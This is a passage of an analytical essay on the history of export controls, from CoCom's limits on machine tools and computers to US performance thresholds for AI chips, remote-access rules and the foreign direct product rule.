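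The biggest practical difference is that chipmaking machines need much more attention after the sale. Many machine tools run for decades with occasional repairs, and McDonnell Douglas discovered only through an inspection that its machines had been diverted to Nanchang. In 2023 a commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to military manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already needed permission and that suppliers typically had staff on site. Those engineers may notice a missing machine, and a government that can withdraw them has influence over equipment its companies sold years ago, but only until Chinese engineers learn to do the work themselves. In 1951, Soviet factories kept producing despite a shortage of spare parts for their foreign machine tools.

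The controls on chips and remote access restrict the computing power Chinese companies have now, and so how many models they can train and run. Even if AI chips count as means of production because they produce models, they do not help their owner make more chips. That requires chipmaking machines, and a shortage of those limits how many chips China can make for itself in the years ahead and so determines how long it will need foreign ones. If China learned to make enough advanced chips, the United States would gain little from refusing to sell or rent its own.

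BIS has to control who uses the chips before training begins, because customs officers cannot stop a trained model at the border the way they could stop a finished part in CoCom's time. CoCom therefore had little need for a rule like the one on remote access.

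## How a rule turns capability into a number

Export control officials care about what a buyer could do with a product, such as use a milling machine to help build a quieter submarine or a chip to improve a Chinese AI model. Exporters and customs officers cannot observe this directly, so they need a proxy they can count or measure, such as the number of axes on the machine or the speed of the chip.

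A proxy works as long as dangerous products score high and ordinary ones score low. It can stop working when ordinary products improve or when a manufacturer designs a product to score just under the limit. Sometimes officials measure the wrong thing from the start.

### Counting axes

In the early 1970s CoCom embargoed machine tools designed for numerical control. This test was already weak by 1972, when an American manufacturer applied to sell three such milling machines to the Kama River truck factory. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) reports that a technical review found comparable machines on sale in Sweden, West Germany and Italy. The US government was considering a proposal to narrow CoCom's definition to exclude such machines, and every member of the licensing committee except the one from the Defense Department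 seemed to support relaxing the controls.

By 2009 the American rule for the most advanced mills and grinders was based on the number of simultaneous axes, with a limit of five. To cut a point on a surface, a machine needs three straight movements to bring the tip of the cutter there and two angles to aim it, just as a place on a globe needs a latitude and a longitude. A third angle would only turn the cutter about its own axis, which it already spins around.

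A propeller or turbine blade twists from root to tip, so the best direction for the cutter changes from point to point, and both angles have to change while the cutter moves. A three-axis machine holds its cutter in one direction. It can still trace a curved surface with a round-ended cutter, but every pass leaves a shallow groove with a ridge beside it. The height of the ridge is roughly

h = s² / 8r

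where s is the distance between passes and r is the radius of the cutter's end. With a 10-millimetre radius and passes 2 millimetres apart, the ridges are 0.05 millimetres high. A five-axis machine can tilt a flatter cutter so that it lies along the surface. If the tilted cutter acts like one with a radius of 100 millimetres, the ridges shrink to 0.005 millimetres. The machine can also reach behind a blade that overlaps its neighbour, where a cutter fixed in one direction would hit the blade in front.

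The word "simultaneous" excludes machines that have five movements but cannot combine them during a cut. The glossary *Dual-Use List Definitions* describes this ability, called contouring control, as varying the speeds of two or more motions in relation to each other to produce the desired shape. It depends on the controller as well as the metal parts, so, according to Watts and colleagues, the United States also restricted software that lets a controller coordinate more than four axes. Without that restriction, a buyer could have ordered a machine with five movements and a limited controller, and upgraded it later.

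An inspector can check the number of axes fairly easily, but licensing officials usually have only the seller's description. Toshiba Machine gave a false one when it sold propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

The number of axes became a less useful sign of what a buyer wanted to make as ordinary factories bought five-axis machines to save time, sometimes for products they could have made with three axes. As a result, makers of moulds for shoe soles needed the same export licence as makers of submarine propellers.

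### Measuring accuracy

American controls on three- and four-axis machines already included an accuracy limit, but the control on five-axis machines did not. Watts and colleagues found American five-axis machines with more than three metres of travel whose positioning error ranged from 3 to 127 microns. The largest error was about forty times the smallest, yet both machines needed a licence under the same control.

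Accuracy is harder to establish than a number of axes, because the result depends on how somebody runs the test. The procedure in *Dual-Use List Definitions* builds on a 1988 international standard and goes roughly like this:

1. Keep the machine and the measuring equipment at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. During the 12 hours, run the machine's slides back and forth exactly as they will run in the test.
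2. Fit any mechanical, electronic or software correction that the seller will export with the machine.
3. Use measuring equipment at least four times as accurate as the machine should be.
4. Move one axis from one end of its travel to the other in steps, at full speed, without going back to the start between measurements. Hold the other axes at the middle of their travel.
5. Report the positioning accuracy and the mean reversal error, which is the average difference between approaching a position from one side and from the other.

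Temperature matters because a one-metre steel bar grows by about 12 microns when it warms by one degree Celsius, which is more than the total error of a good small machine. The second step closes a loophole that would let a seller test the machine without its correction software, obtain a poor score, and then ship the software with the machine.

The same machine can have different accuracy figures under different measurement standards. Watts and colleagues found one model with an error of 8 microns under an international standard and 4 under a Japanese one. Another had an error of 3 microns under the Japanese standard and 10 under a German one. A limit of 6 microns would have controlled or exempted each machine depending on the standard used, so an accuracy limit has to name the standard as well as the number.

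An accuracy limit also has to allow for size, because a long slide is harder to make accurate than a short one. Watts and colleagues concluded that countries outside the main control agreements could supply machines with less than two metres of travel and an error of 8 microns or more. For machines with two to three metres of travel, the figure was 16 microns. A single limit for all sizes would be either too strict for small machines or too loose for large ones, which can make parts for aircraft and ships.

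Even a well-designed test of this kind covers only straight-line movement, not the two rotations that distinguish a five-axis machine. Suppose a rotating table is wrong by ten seconds of arc, less than three thousandths of a degree. Half a metre from the centre, the surface of the part will be about 24 microns out of place, however accurate the slides are. Most of the companies that Watts and colleagues surveyed, along with the government's measurement institute, wanted to use volumetric accuracy, the error anywhere in the machine's working space. But the industry had not widely adopted any standard for measuring it. The study's recommended limit on straight-line accuracy was therefore a sensible second best.

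### Computer speed

Officials have always rated computers by speed, but they have changed the definition several times. In the 1970s CoCom used the processing data rate, which was roughly the number of bits that a computer could work through in a second. In simplified form:

processing data rate = bits per operation / seconds per operation

The Nixon administration's limit of 32 million bits per second corresponds to a million operations per second on 32-bit numbers, ignoring the bits in the instructions.

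In 1991 composite theoretical performance replaced this measure. The new formula started with R, the number of operations a processor could perform each second, in millions, and adjusted it for the length in bits of the numbers involved, W:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + W/96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. Officials then added up the values of all the processors in a computer. If the processors shared memory, each one after the first counted for three-quarters of its value, because processors lose some time coordinating. The total was in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.

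The government had to keep raising the limits as computers improved. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* describes that month's change as the sixth revision of the controls on high-performance computers and attributes it to rapid technological advances. The revision raised the main limit for countries such as China and Russia from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. President Bush raised it again a year later, to 190,000.

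The United States changed the formula again in April 2006. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance, or APP, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second on numbers with a decimal point. The simplified formula is:

APP = sum over all processors of (calculations per clock cycle × clock cycles per second × weight)

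Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies each processor's speed by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. An ordinary processor that performs 16 of these calculations per cycle, at 3 billion cycles a second, has a raw speed of 48 billion calculations a second. Its APP is 0.3 times that, or 0.0144 weighted teraflops (WT).

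In 2006 the limit was 0.75 WT, so a computer with 53 of these processors would have exceeded it. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in 2015, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. By 2023 the limit was 70 WT, 93 times the 2006 level, and a computer would have needed 4,862 of the same processors to exceed it.

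### The array processors of 1970

As ordinary speeds rise, a limit gradually becomes outdated, and officials can see this coming. They are much less likely to notice a machine that is unremarkable by the official measure but very good at one military task.

In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed an American company to sell the Soviet Union five systems for recording and analysing seismic data. Oil companies use such systems to search for underground structures that may contain petroleum. Their office equipment contained array transform processors, which carry out the same arithmetic very quickly on long rows of measurements. This can help an oil company pick out faint echoes from deep rock or a navy pick out the faint sound of a submarine.

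GAO found that the licensing officials analysed the software in detail, compared the equipment's speed and capacity with the export limits, and considered whether the system would help the Soviet Union produce more oil. Most of the system fell well within the limits. The officials also knew that the United States had licensed similar systems to three East European countries and that the applicant's foreign competitors reportedly sold comparable ones. But nobody at any level raised the possibility that the processors could be used against submarines.

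The Naval Research Laboratory recognised the military potential of array processors as soon as engineers developed them in 1967, and began to build its own. When a manufacturer announced the first commercial model in mid-1968, press reports widely mentioned anti-submarine warfare. But nobody required the Defense Department to ask its researchers about the application, and officials treated array processors as ordinary computer equipment until the United States put them on its control list, more than ten years after their invention.

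GAO could not determine whether the reviewers were careless or did not know about the technology. It examined eight controversial exports and found that officials had recognised the military risk in the other seven, though they approved most of them anyway. This case is therefore weak evidence about how often numerical limits mislead reviewers, but it illustrates how that can happen. Because the processors compared favourably with the limits, the officials had little reason to ask what else the processors could do.

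The current American computer entry names array processors and digital signal processors. Another entry covers chips built for the Fourier transform, a calculation that separates a signal into its component frequencies, if they can transform 1,024 numbers in less than a thousandth of a second. This threshold measures speed on one task rather than general speed, and something like it would have been more useful in 1970.

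### The 2022 test for AI chips

AI chips are also specialised. Developers usually train and run models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because models tolerate rounding errors well and chips can process short numbers much faster. APP, the main measure of computer performance, doesn't count calculations on such short numbers, so a chip could be extremely good at AI and still score modestly.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a test with two parts, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both:

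- **Processing power.** The number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, is 4,800 or more.
- **Transfer speed.** The chip can exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. BIS gave the example of two chips, one that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and another that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits, which both score 4,800. The unit is close to CoCom's old processing data rate, which also multiplied operations by bits. On that rough comparison, the 2022 limit for a single chip was 150 million times the Nixon administration's limit for a whole computer.

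The transfer speed matters because the many chips that train a large model constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle. BIS treated fast links as a sign that a manufacturer had built a chip to work with many others in this way.

BIS took several precautions against misleading measurements. It used the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. If a chip handled several bit lengths, BIS used the one that gave the highest score. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, which lets manufacturers advertise a higher speed, but BIS did not count this increase. The transfer limit also covered any chip programmable to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a manufacturer could not comply by shipping a fast chip set to a lower transfer speed.

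Nvidia could still make a chip that really was slower in one respect. Its A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. The chip exceeded the first limit by 4 percent and met the second exactly, so BIS probably set both limits to catch it. Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but links that carry 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 is the same kind of variant of the H100, Nvidia's next and much faster chip.

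The A800 shows a weakness in any rule that covers a product only if it meets two conditions. The manufacturer can choose whichever condition is easier to fail. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third and left its arithmetic speed unchanged. A buyer that divided the work cleverly could lose much less than a third of its training speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2023 that some chips the original rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

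### The 2023 test

The test that took effect in November 2023 dropped transfer speed altogether. BIS also replaced the old processing score with total processing performance (TPP), because companies had complained that they could count operations in several ways. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. BIS now specified that this counts as two operations:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × bit length

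The total includes every processing unit on the chip. In 2023, BIS also redefined the bit length so that it depends only on the numbers the chip multiplies together. The 2022 definition used the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers often keeps its running total in 32 bits, so someone reading that definition literally could have multiplied by 32 instead of 8 and quadrupled the score.

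A limit on TPP alone would have invited manufacturers to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area includes only processor silicon made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the chip's surface and are typical of advanced factories. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with older, planar transistors.

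The two measures define a stricter and a less strict tier:

| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Stricter |
| 2,400 to less than 4,800 | 1.6 to less than 5.92 | Less strict |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to less than 5.92 | Less strict |

Suppose a manufacturer cut an A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 6, just over the limit of 5.92, so all three would fall into the stricter tier. Density stops mattering only below a TPP of 1,600, and a buyer would then need more than three chips to match the processing power of one at the main limit.

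BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer had not designed or marketed them for data centres. It wanted to avoid catching more and more consumer chips as they improved, as had happened with five-axis machine tools. But the exclusion partly replaces a measurement with a judgement about marketing, which doesn't affect the calculations a chip can perform in a data centre.

The table below applies both tests to five Nvidia chips. The calculations use Nvidia's published speeds for the server versions, and die areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others. They assume that the H20's die is the same size as the H100's.

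| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Transfer speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

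The H100, for example, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Under the 2022 test, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which had more than three times the processing power of the prohibited A100.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. It performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its density of 2.9 is about 9 percent below the limit of 3.2. On a 400-square-millimetre die, the same processing power would have given a density of 5.92, exactly the threshold for the stricter tier. To stay outside both tiers, Nvidia had to use a die larger than 740 square millimetres, which is expensive for a chip with such modest processing power.

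In this respect the 2023 test worked. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100, whereas the H800 had the same processing power as the H100.

But BIS had stopped limiting the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia could restore them to the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Faster memory is a considerable advantage for running a trained model. To produce each new word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory but may do relatively little arithmetic with each number, so memory speed often determines how quickly the answer appears. The test was designed around training, so it was a poor measure of how useful the H20 would be for running trained models.

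In January 2026, BIS included memory bandwidth in its test for which chips it would consider licensing for China case by case. Under the Federal Register notice, a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The notice gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published speeds give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limit just high enough to let the MI325X through, after apparently setting one in 2022 just low enough to catch a particular chip.

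Officials can easily defend limits drawn this way when they publish them, because everyone knows which products they cover. But the limits are a poor guide to how much computing power is dangerous. There is no known change in what an AI model can do at a TPP of 4,800, and a designer who keeps a chip to 4,799 sacrifices almost no performance.

### From one chip to a data centre

For its 2022 control on supercomputers, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, or a cube with sides of 10.6 metres. The volume limit distinguishes a single machine from computers scattered around a building, but it also gives builders a reason to spread the equipment out.

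The November 2026 rule on remote access uses TPP instead. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre could supply 757 H100s and stay just under the threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports the conversion by equating the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's national quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 TPP each. The same threshold equals 2,404 A100s or 5,068 H20s.

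By industry standards, 758 H100s is a small number. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 has 26 times as much processing power. The new threshold is also fairly close to the earlier definition of a supercomputer, which was 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits. Multiplying performance by bit length gives 6,400,000 in the same units for both, and the new threshold is nearly twice that. The comparison is loose because AI chips usually score much higher on TPP at 8 or 16 bits than they would at 64.

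How much the threshold restricts Chinese companies depends partly on whether BIS adds together different customers' use. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies" in embargoed countries, while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a supply to "an entity". Ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each from the same data centre would exceed the threshold if BIS counted them together, but none would come close if it counted them separately.

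TPP also measures speed, not the total amount of work. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets twelve times as much computing as one that rents them for a month, but both have the same aggregate TPP. A company limited by the threshold can therefore make up for some of the lost speed by running its chips for longer. It could also stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly. It would be much easier for running a finished model, since each data centre can keep its own copy and answer its own users.

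## How sellers outside the United States were bound

American limits on computing power or machine accuracy clearly apply to a company shipping goods from California. But the Soviet Union could also buy milling machines from Japan, and China can buy lithography machines from the Netherlands and order chips from Taiwan. During the Cold War, Washington relied mainly on allied governments to restrict their own exporters. Since 2020 it has relied more on a claim that foreign products made with American technology fall under American law.

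### A committee without a treaty

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, its founders probably never wrote their understanding down. They agreed to follow the rules they adopted unanimously, and each government applied those rules through its own export law. CoCom could not punish anyone, and a government could go ahead with a sale the committee had rejected by calling it a matter of national interest, though members did this only about 12 times in 30 years.

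The unanimity rule favoured the United States at first. The early embargo lists drew heavily on American proposals, and the United States could veto the removal of any listed item. But the rule also let any other member block an addition.

Members wanted CoCom to stay informal. West German officials said in 1979 that it would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because national parliaments would have to debate the embargo in public and the French would refuse to acknowledge their part in it.

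### Aid and the Battle Act

American aid helped maintain the arrangement. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Congress used this dependence on aid to back the embargo when it passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act, in October 1951. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

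Under the Act, a government that knowingly allowed a listed strategic item to go to the Soviet bloc would lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The president could make no exception for arms or nuclear materials. For other listed goods, such as petroleum and important equipment for making weapons, he could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, but he had to give Congress his reasons.

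No president ever cut off aid under the Act. This could mean that the threat worked, or that American officials did not want a quarrel with their allies. They had a way to avoid one, because if CoCom approved an ally's sale as an exception, the president could cite that approval as a reason to continue the aid.

The threat weakened as Europe recovered. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth about $2.5 billion, compared with $2 billion in American aid. In 1957 Britain relaxed its controls on China to match those on the Soviet Union without waiting for the others to agree. The GAO reports that the other members went along because they saw no alternative, even though the United States was still providing substantial aid. Congress replaced the Battle Act in 1979, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

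CoCom outlived American aid by decades, so its members must have had other reasons to stay. Most belonged to NATO, an alliance against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba renewed their concern about the Soviet threat. They also had fairly little trade to lose. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts their trade with Warsaw Pact countries at no more than 10 percent of their total.

Some members found the embargo convenient. If China or the Soviet Union pressed Japan to sell it strategic machinery, the Japanese government could blame the CoCom list for its refusal. West German officials thought that without CoCom, Japan would be less careful about its exports to Eastern Europe. They also believed that German companies unofficially watched for violations because they did not want to lose sales to a competitor that broke the rules.

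### A second American licence

The United States never relied entirely on its allies' consent. It was the only CoCom member that required a licence for re-exports. A French company that had bought an American component under licence needed a new licence from Washington to resell it to Poland, as well as permission from its own government and from CoCom. Other members felt that this showed distrust of their controls. In 1973 American officials considered dropping the requirement for fellow members but kept it because they thought many of those members' controls were less effective than their own.

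GAO examined 76 requests for approval that CoCom had resolved in late 1977. The 28 that needed an American re-export licence took an average of 189 days, and the other 48 took 57. These averages overstate the usual delay, because GAO deliberately included every request that had been rejected or withdrawn. In its random sample of requests that members submitted and approved in 1977, the averages were 37 and 29 days. But companies could not know in advance which requests would take a long time, and GAO found that some were replacing American components to avoid the problem.

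French officials suspected that Washington used these delays to help American exporters, though American policy could also help French ones. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company eventually won the contract.

### The pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s, Western European companies were preparing to supply a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. According to Hardt and Gold's *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (1982), European governments hoped to rely less on oil from the Middle East and other OPEC countries, and their struggling engineering firms needed the orders. They write that the Reagan administration feared that Moscow would threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis, and that it would spend its earnings on Western technology.

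The pipeline needed compressors to push the gas along. French, German, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply them, but all relied on rotors patented by the American company General Electric. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, so General Electric could no longer ship the rotors.

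The ban did not cover the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique, which already had a licence from General Electric to make the rotors itself. In February 1982 the State Department advised against extending the ban to such companies, at least for the time being, because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures (CIA, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, 1982). In June Reagan announced that he was extending it anyway, to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences (Reagan Library, 1982).

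The European Community (1982) protested that this broke international law. A government may normally regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do abroad, but a French company working in France from an American design fits neither description. The Community wrote that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also objected that the new rules covered some companies regardless of when they had received the American technology. It pointed out that Washington had justified the ban on grounds of foreign policy, not national security, and that American law itself restricted American companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

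European governments told their companies to honour their contracts. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries to make and ship its compressors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which supported Reagan. Washington responded by barring exports of American oil and gas equipment to the companies that defied it. Even Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

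Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In an address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to strengthen their controls on strategic goods, study alternatives to Soviet gas, and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas during the study. He called this a victory for all the allies. Four days earlier, Secretary of State George Shultz had told the National Security Council that the allies had avoided discussing the sanctions during the talks, which let them feel they were not negotiating under duress, according to minutes held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

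The administration had estimated that the extended ban would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee that the embargo alone was unlikely to cause significant delays, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union. The sanctions may have made the allies more willing to discuss stricter controls, but Alsthom-Atlantique still had the knowledge that General Electric had already given it.

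### Why Wassenaar cannot enforce an embargo

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member that refuses a sale cannot stop another member from making it. Wassenaar's common list includes the most advanced lithography machines, for example, but does not oblige the Netherlands to withhold them from China. The Dutch government does so under its own law.

Wassenaar also has 42 members with much less in common than CoCom's 17, and one of them is Russia. Vaughan and Feng (2022) note in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* that Russia can block updates to the list because the organisation works by consensus. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Russia has obstructed such updates and has used the information members share to gather intelligence.

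CoCom's unanimity rule allowed a single objection to stop a sale, while under Wassenaar's an objection can stop a new control but not a sale.

### A chip designed in China and made in Taiwan

The American alternative is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it* dates the first version to 1959. The pipeline sanctions likewise covered foreign goods made from American technical data.

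Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. The chip has no American parts and never enters the United States. American law can still apply to it, as follows:

1. **The design leaves China.** The October 2022 licence requirement for designs made with certain American software may apply. Fenwick's *BIS Significantly Restricts Chinese Access to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* says BIS justified this requirement by a "historic precedent" of chips designed by Chinese organisations being diverted.
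2. **TSMC makes the chip.** The chip passes the production test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also passes if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself such a product. An etching machine built from controlled American technology can be enough.
3. **The chip is powerful enough.** The rule for advanced computing covers only chips and computers above the performance limits, and not every chip that TSMC makes with the same machine.
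4. **The chip is going to a covered destination.** In 2022 this meant China. Other versions of the rule depend on who the customer is.
5. **BIS's licensing rules apply.** Passing these tests only brings the chip under American export rules. TSMC then has to work out separately whether this chip, customer and use require a licence. For a powerful AI chip going to Shanghai, they do.

The last two steps are easy to confuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* states that some foreign goods under American jurisdiction need no licence. In February 2022 the bureau moved the different versions of the rule into one section of its regulations to make this clearer (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

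Under a separate rule, foreign products that contain American parts normally come under American export rules only if those parts make up more than a set share of the product's value, usually 25 percent. A manufacturer can escape that rule by using fewer American parts, but the foreign direct product rule may still cover the product because of how it is made.

### From Huawei to chipmaking machines

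BIS first used the rule on a large scale in May 2020, to stop foreign factories from making chips to Huawei's designs with American tools. Crowell's *BIS Creates a Special "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei* (2020) notes that the change took effect immediately but gave factories 120 days to deliver chips already in production. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended its shipments by the deadline.

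Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rule again in August. According to its *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table*, the Huawei version of the rule can now cover any kind of foreign-made item if it was made with certain American electronics, computing or telecommunications technology and the seller knows of a specified connection with Huawei.

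In October 2022 BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for advanced chips and computers and another for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. It also widened an existing version that applied to certain listed organisations.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to chipmaking equipment through two new versions. One depends on the machine's destination, and the other applies to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* points out that such rules can cover products with no American content.

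The new versions of the rule can also cover a foreign machine because it contains a chip made with American technology. This covers a great deal, since modern chipmaking machines need chips to control them, and the trade-policy analyst Emily Kilcrease says that virtually no chip can be made without some American equipment or design software. But BIS exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other allied countries. The rule therefore mattered most to exporters in places without an exemption, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

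### The Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own controls in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. The Netherlands followed in September with controls on several types, including the more advanced DUV lithography machines. Neither government named China as the target in its rules.

These controls took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones of October 2022. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile DUV machines. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, which gave buyers less opportunity to stockpile.

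The allies agreed partly under American pressure. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former Biden administration official who said the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress", with American legal powers as "hammers in the background". The administration later told allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to give China access to advanced technology.

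The governments continued to disagree about older machines. The first Dutch controls left out some DUV models that Chinese factories could still use to make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over such machines if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory, even if they contained almost no American parts. It exempted machines if the exporting country had its own controls on them. This led the Dutch government to require its own licences for these models from September 2024, which gave it back the decision over their export and let ASML apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

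Servicing is harder to settle because ASML's sales contracts include maintenance and software updates. When American officials asked ASML to stop providing these to Chinese customers, they were asking it to break contracts that were lawful when signed. The Europeans had raised the same objection over the pipeline. Japan resisted an American request to restrict sales of chipmaking chemicals, an important Japanese export. South Korean companies reduced their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, although their own government had passed no such controls.

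In 2026 the United States again acted alone. When BIS issued its November rule on remote access, it warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List if they helped customers evade the rule, and might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerated evasion. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule came amid predictions of intense congressional oversight.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

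The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American attempt to control chips outside China, hardly took effect. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with broad exemptions for eighteen close allies and partners. Most other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off.

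The rule was meant partly to prevent smuggling and the building of data centres abroad for Chinese customers. But it also treated some American allies less favourably than others. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were not among the eighteen countries, so they faced limits that Germany and Spain did not. CoCom had never restricted its own members in this way.

Foreign governments and technology companies protested the rule. In May 2025, days before most of its requirements would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. During those eighteen months, exporters could not be sure which parts they still had to follow, because some repeated earlier BIS guidance.

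BIS kept one important part, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster says still applies to every destination. An advanced chip made in Taiwan can therefore fall under American export rules even if it is going to France. It may not need a licence, but BIS can extend the licensing requirement to a new country without first having to claim authority over the chip, as it did in November 2026 with the five countries it considered diversion risks.

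### Consent compared with legal reach

An allied government that agrees with a control can enforce it much better than Washington can from abroad. It can inspect shipments at its own ports, search a company's offices and prosecute violators. But it may agree to less than Washington wants, and its officials may not try hard to enforce a rule they only half support. American officials and businessmen complained about this throughout CoCom's history, though much of their evidence was anecdotal.

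Applying U.S. law to foreign sellers is faster than negotiating controls with their governments. The United States stopped TSMC's shipments to Huawei within four months, but needed most of a year to get Dutch and Japanese controls into force. Applying U.S. law also doesn't require allies to agree on how dangerous China is, which would be hard to achieve. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China, the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese military threat, and China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

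A company obeys a foreign government's rule only if disobeying would hurt it more than obeying. In 1982 European companies already had the technology they needed, and their own governments told them to use it. In 2020 TSMC still needed American machines, spare parts and software, and Taiwan's government depended on the United States for its defence. Like the Battle Act, which depended on Europe's need for aid, the 2020 rule worked because TSMC needed continuing supplies from the United States, and it could weaken if that need shrank.

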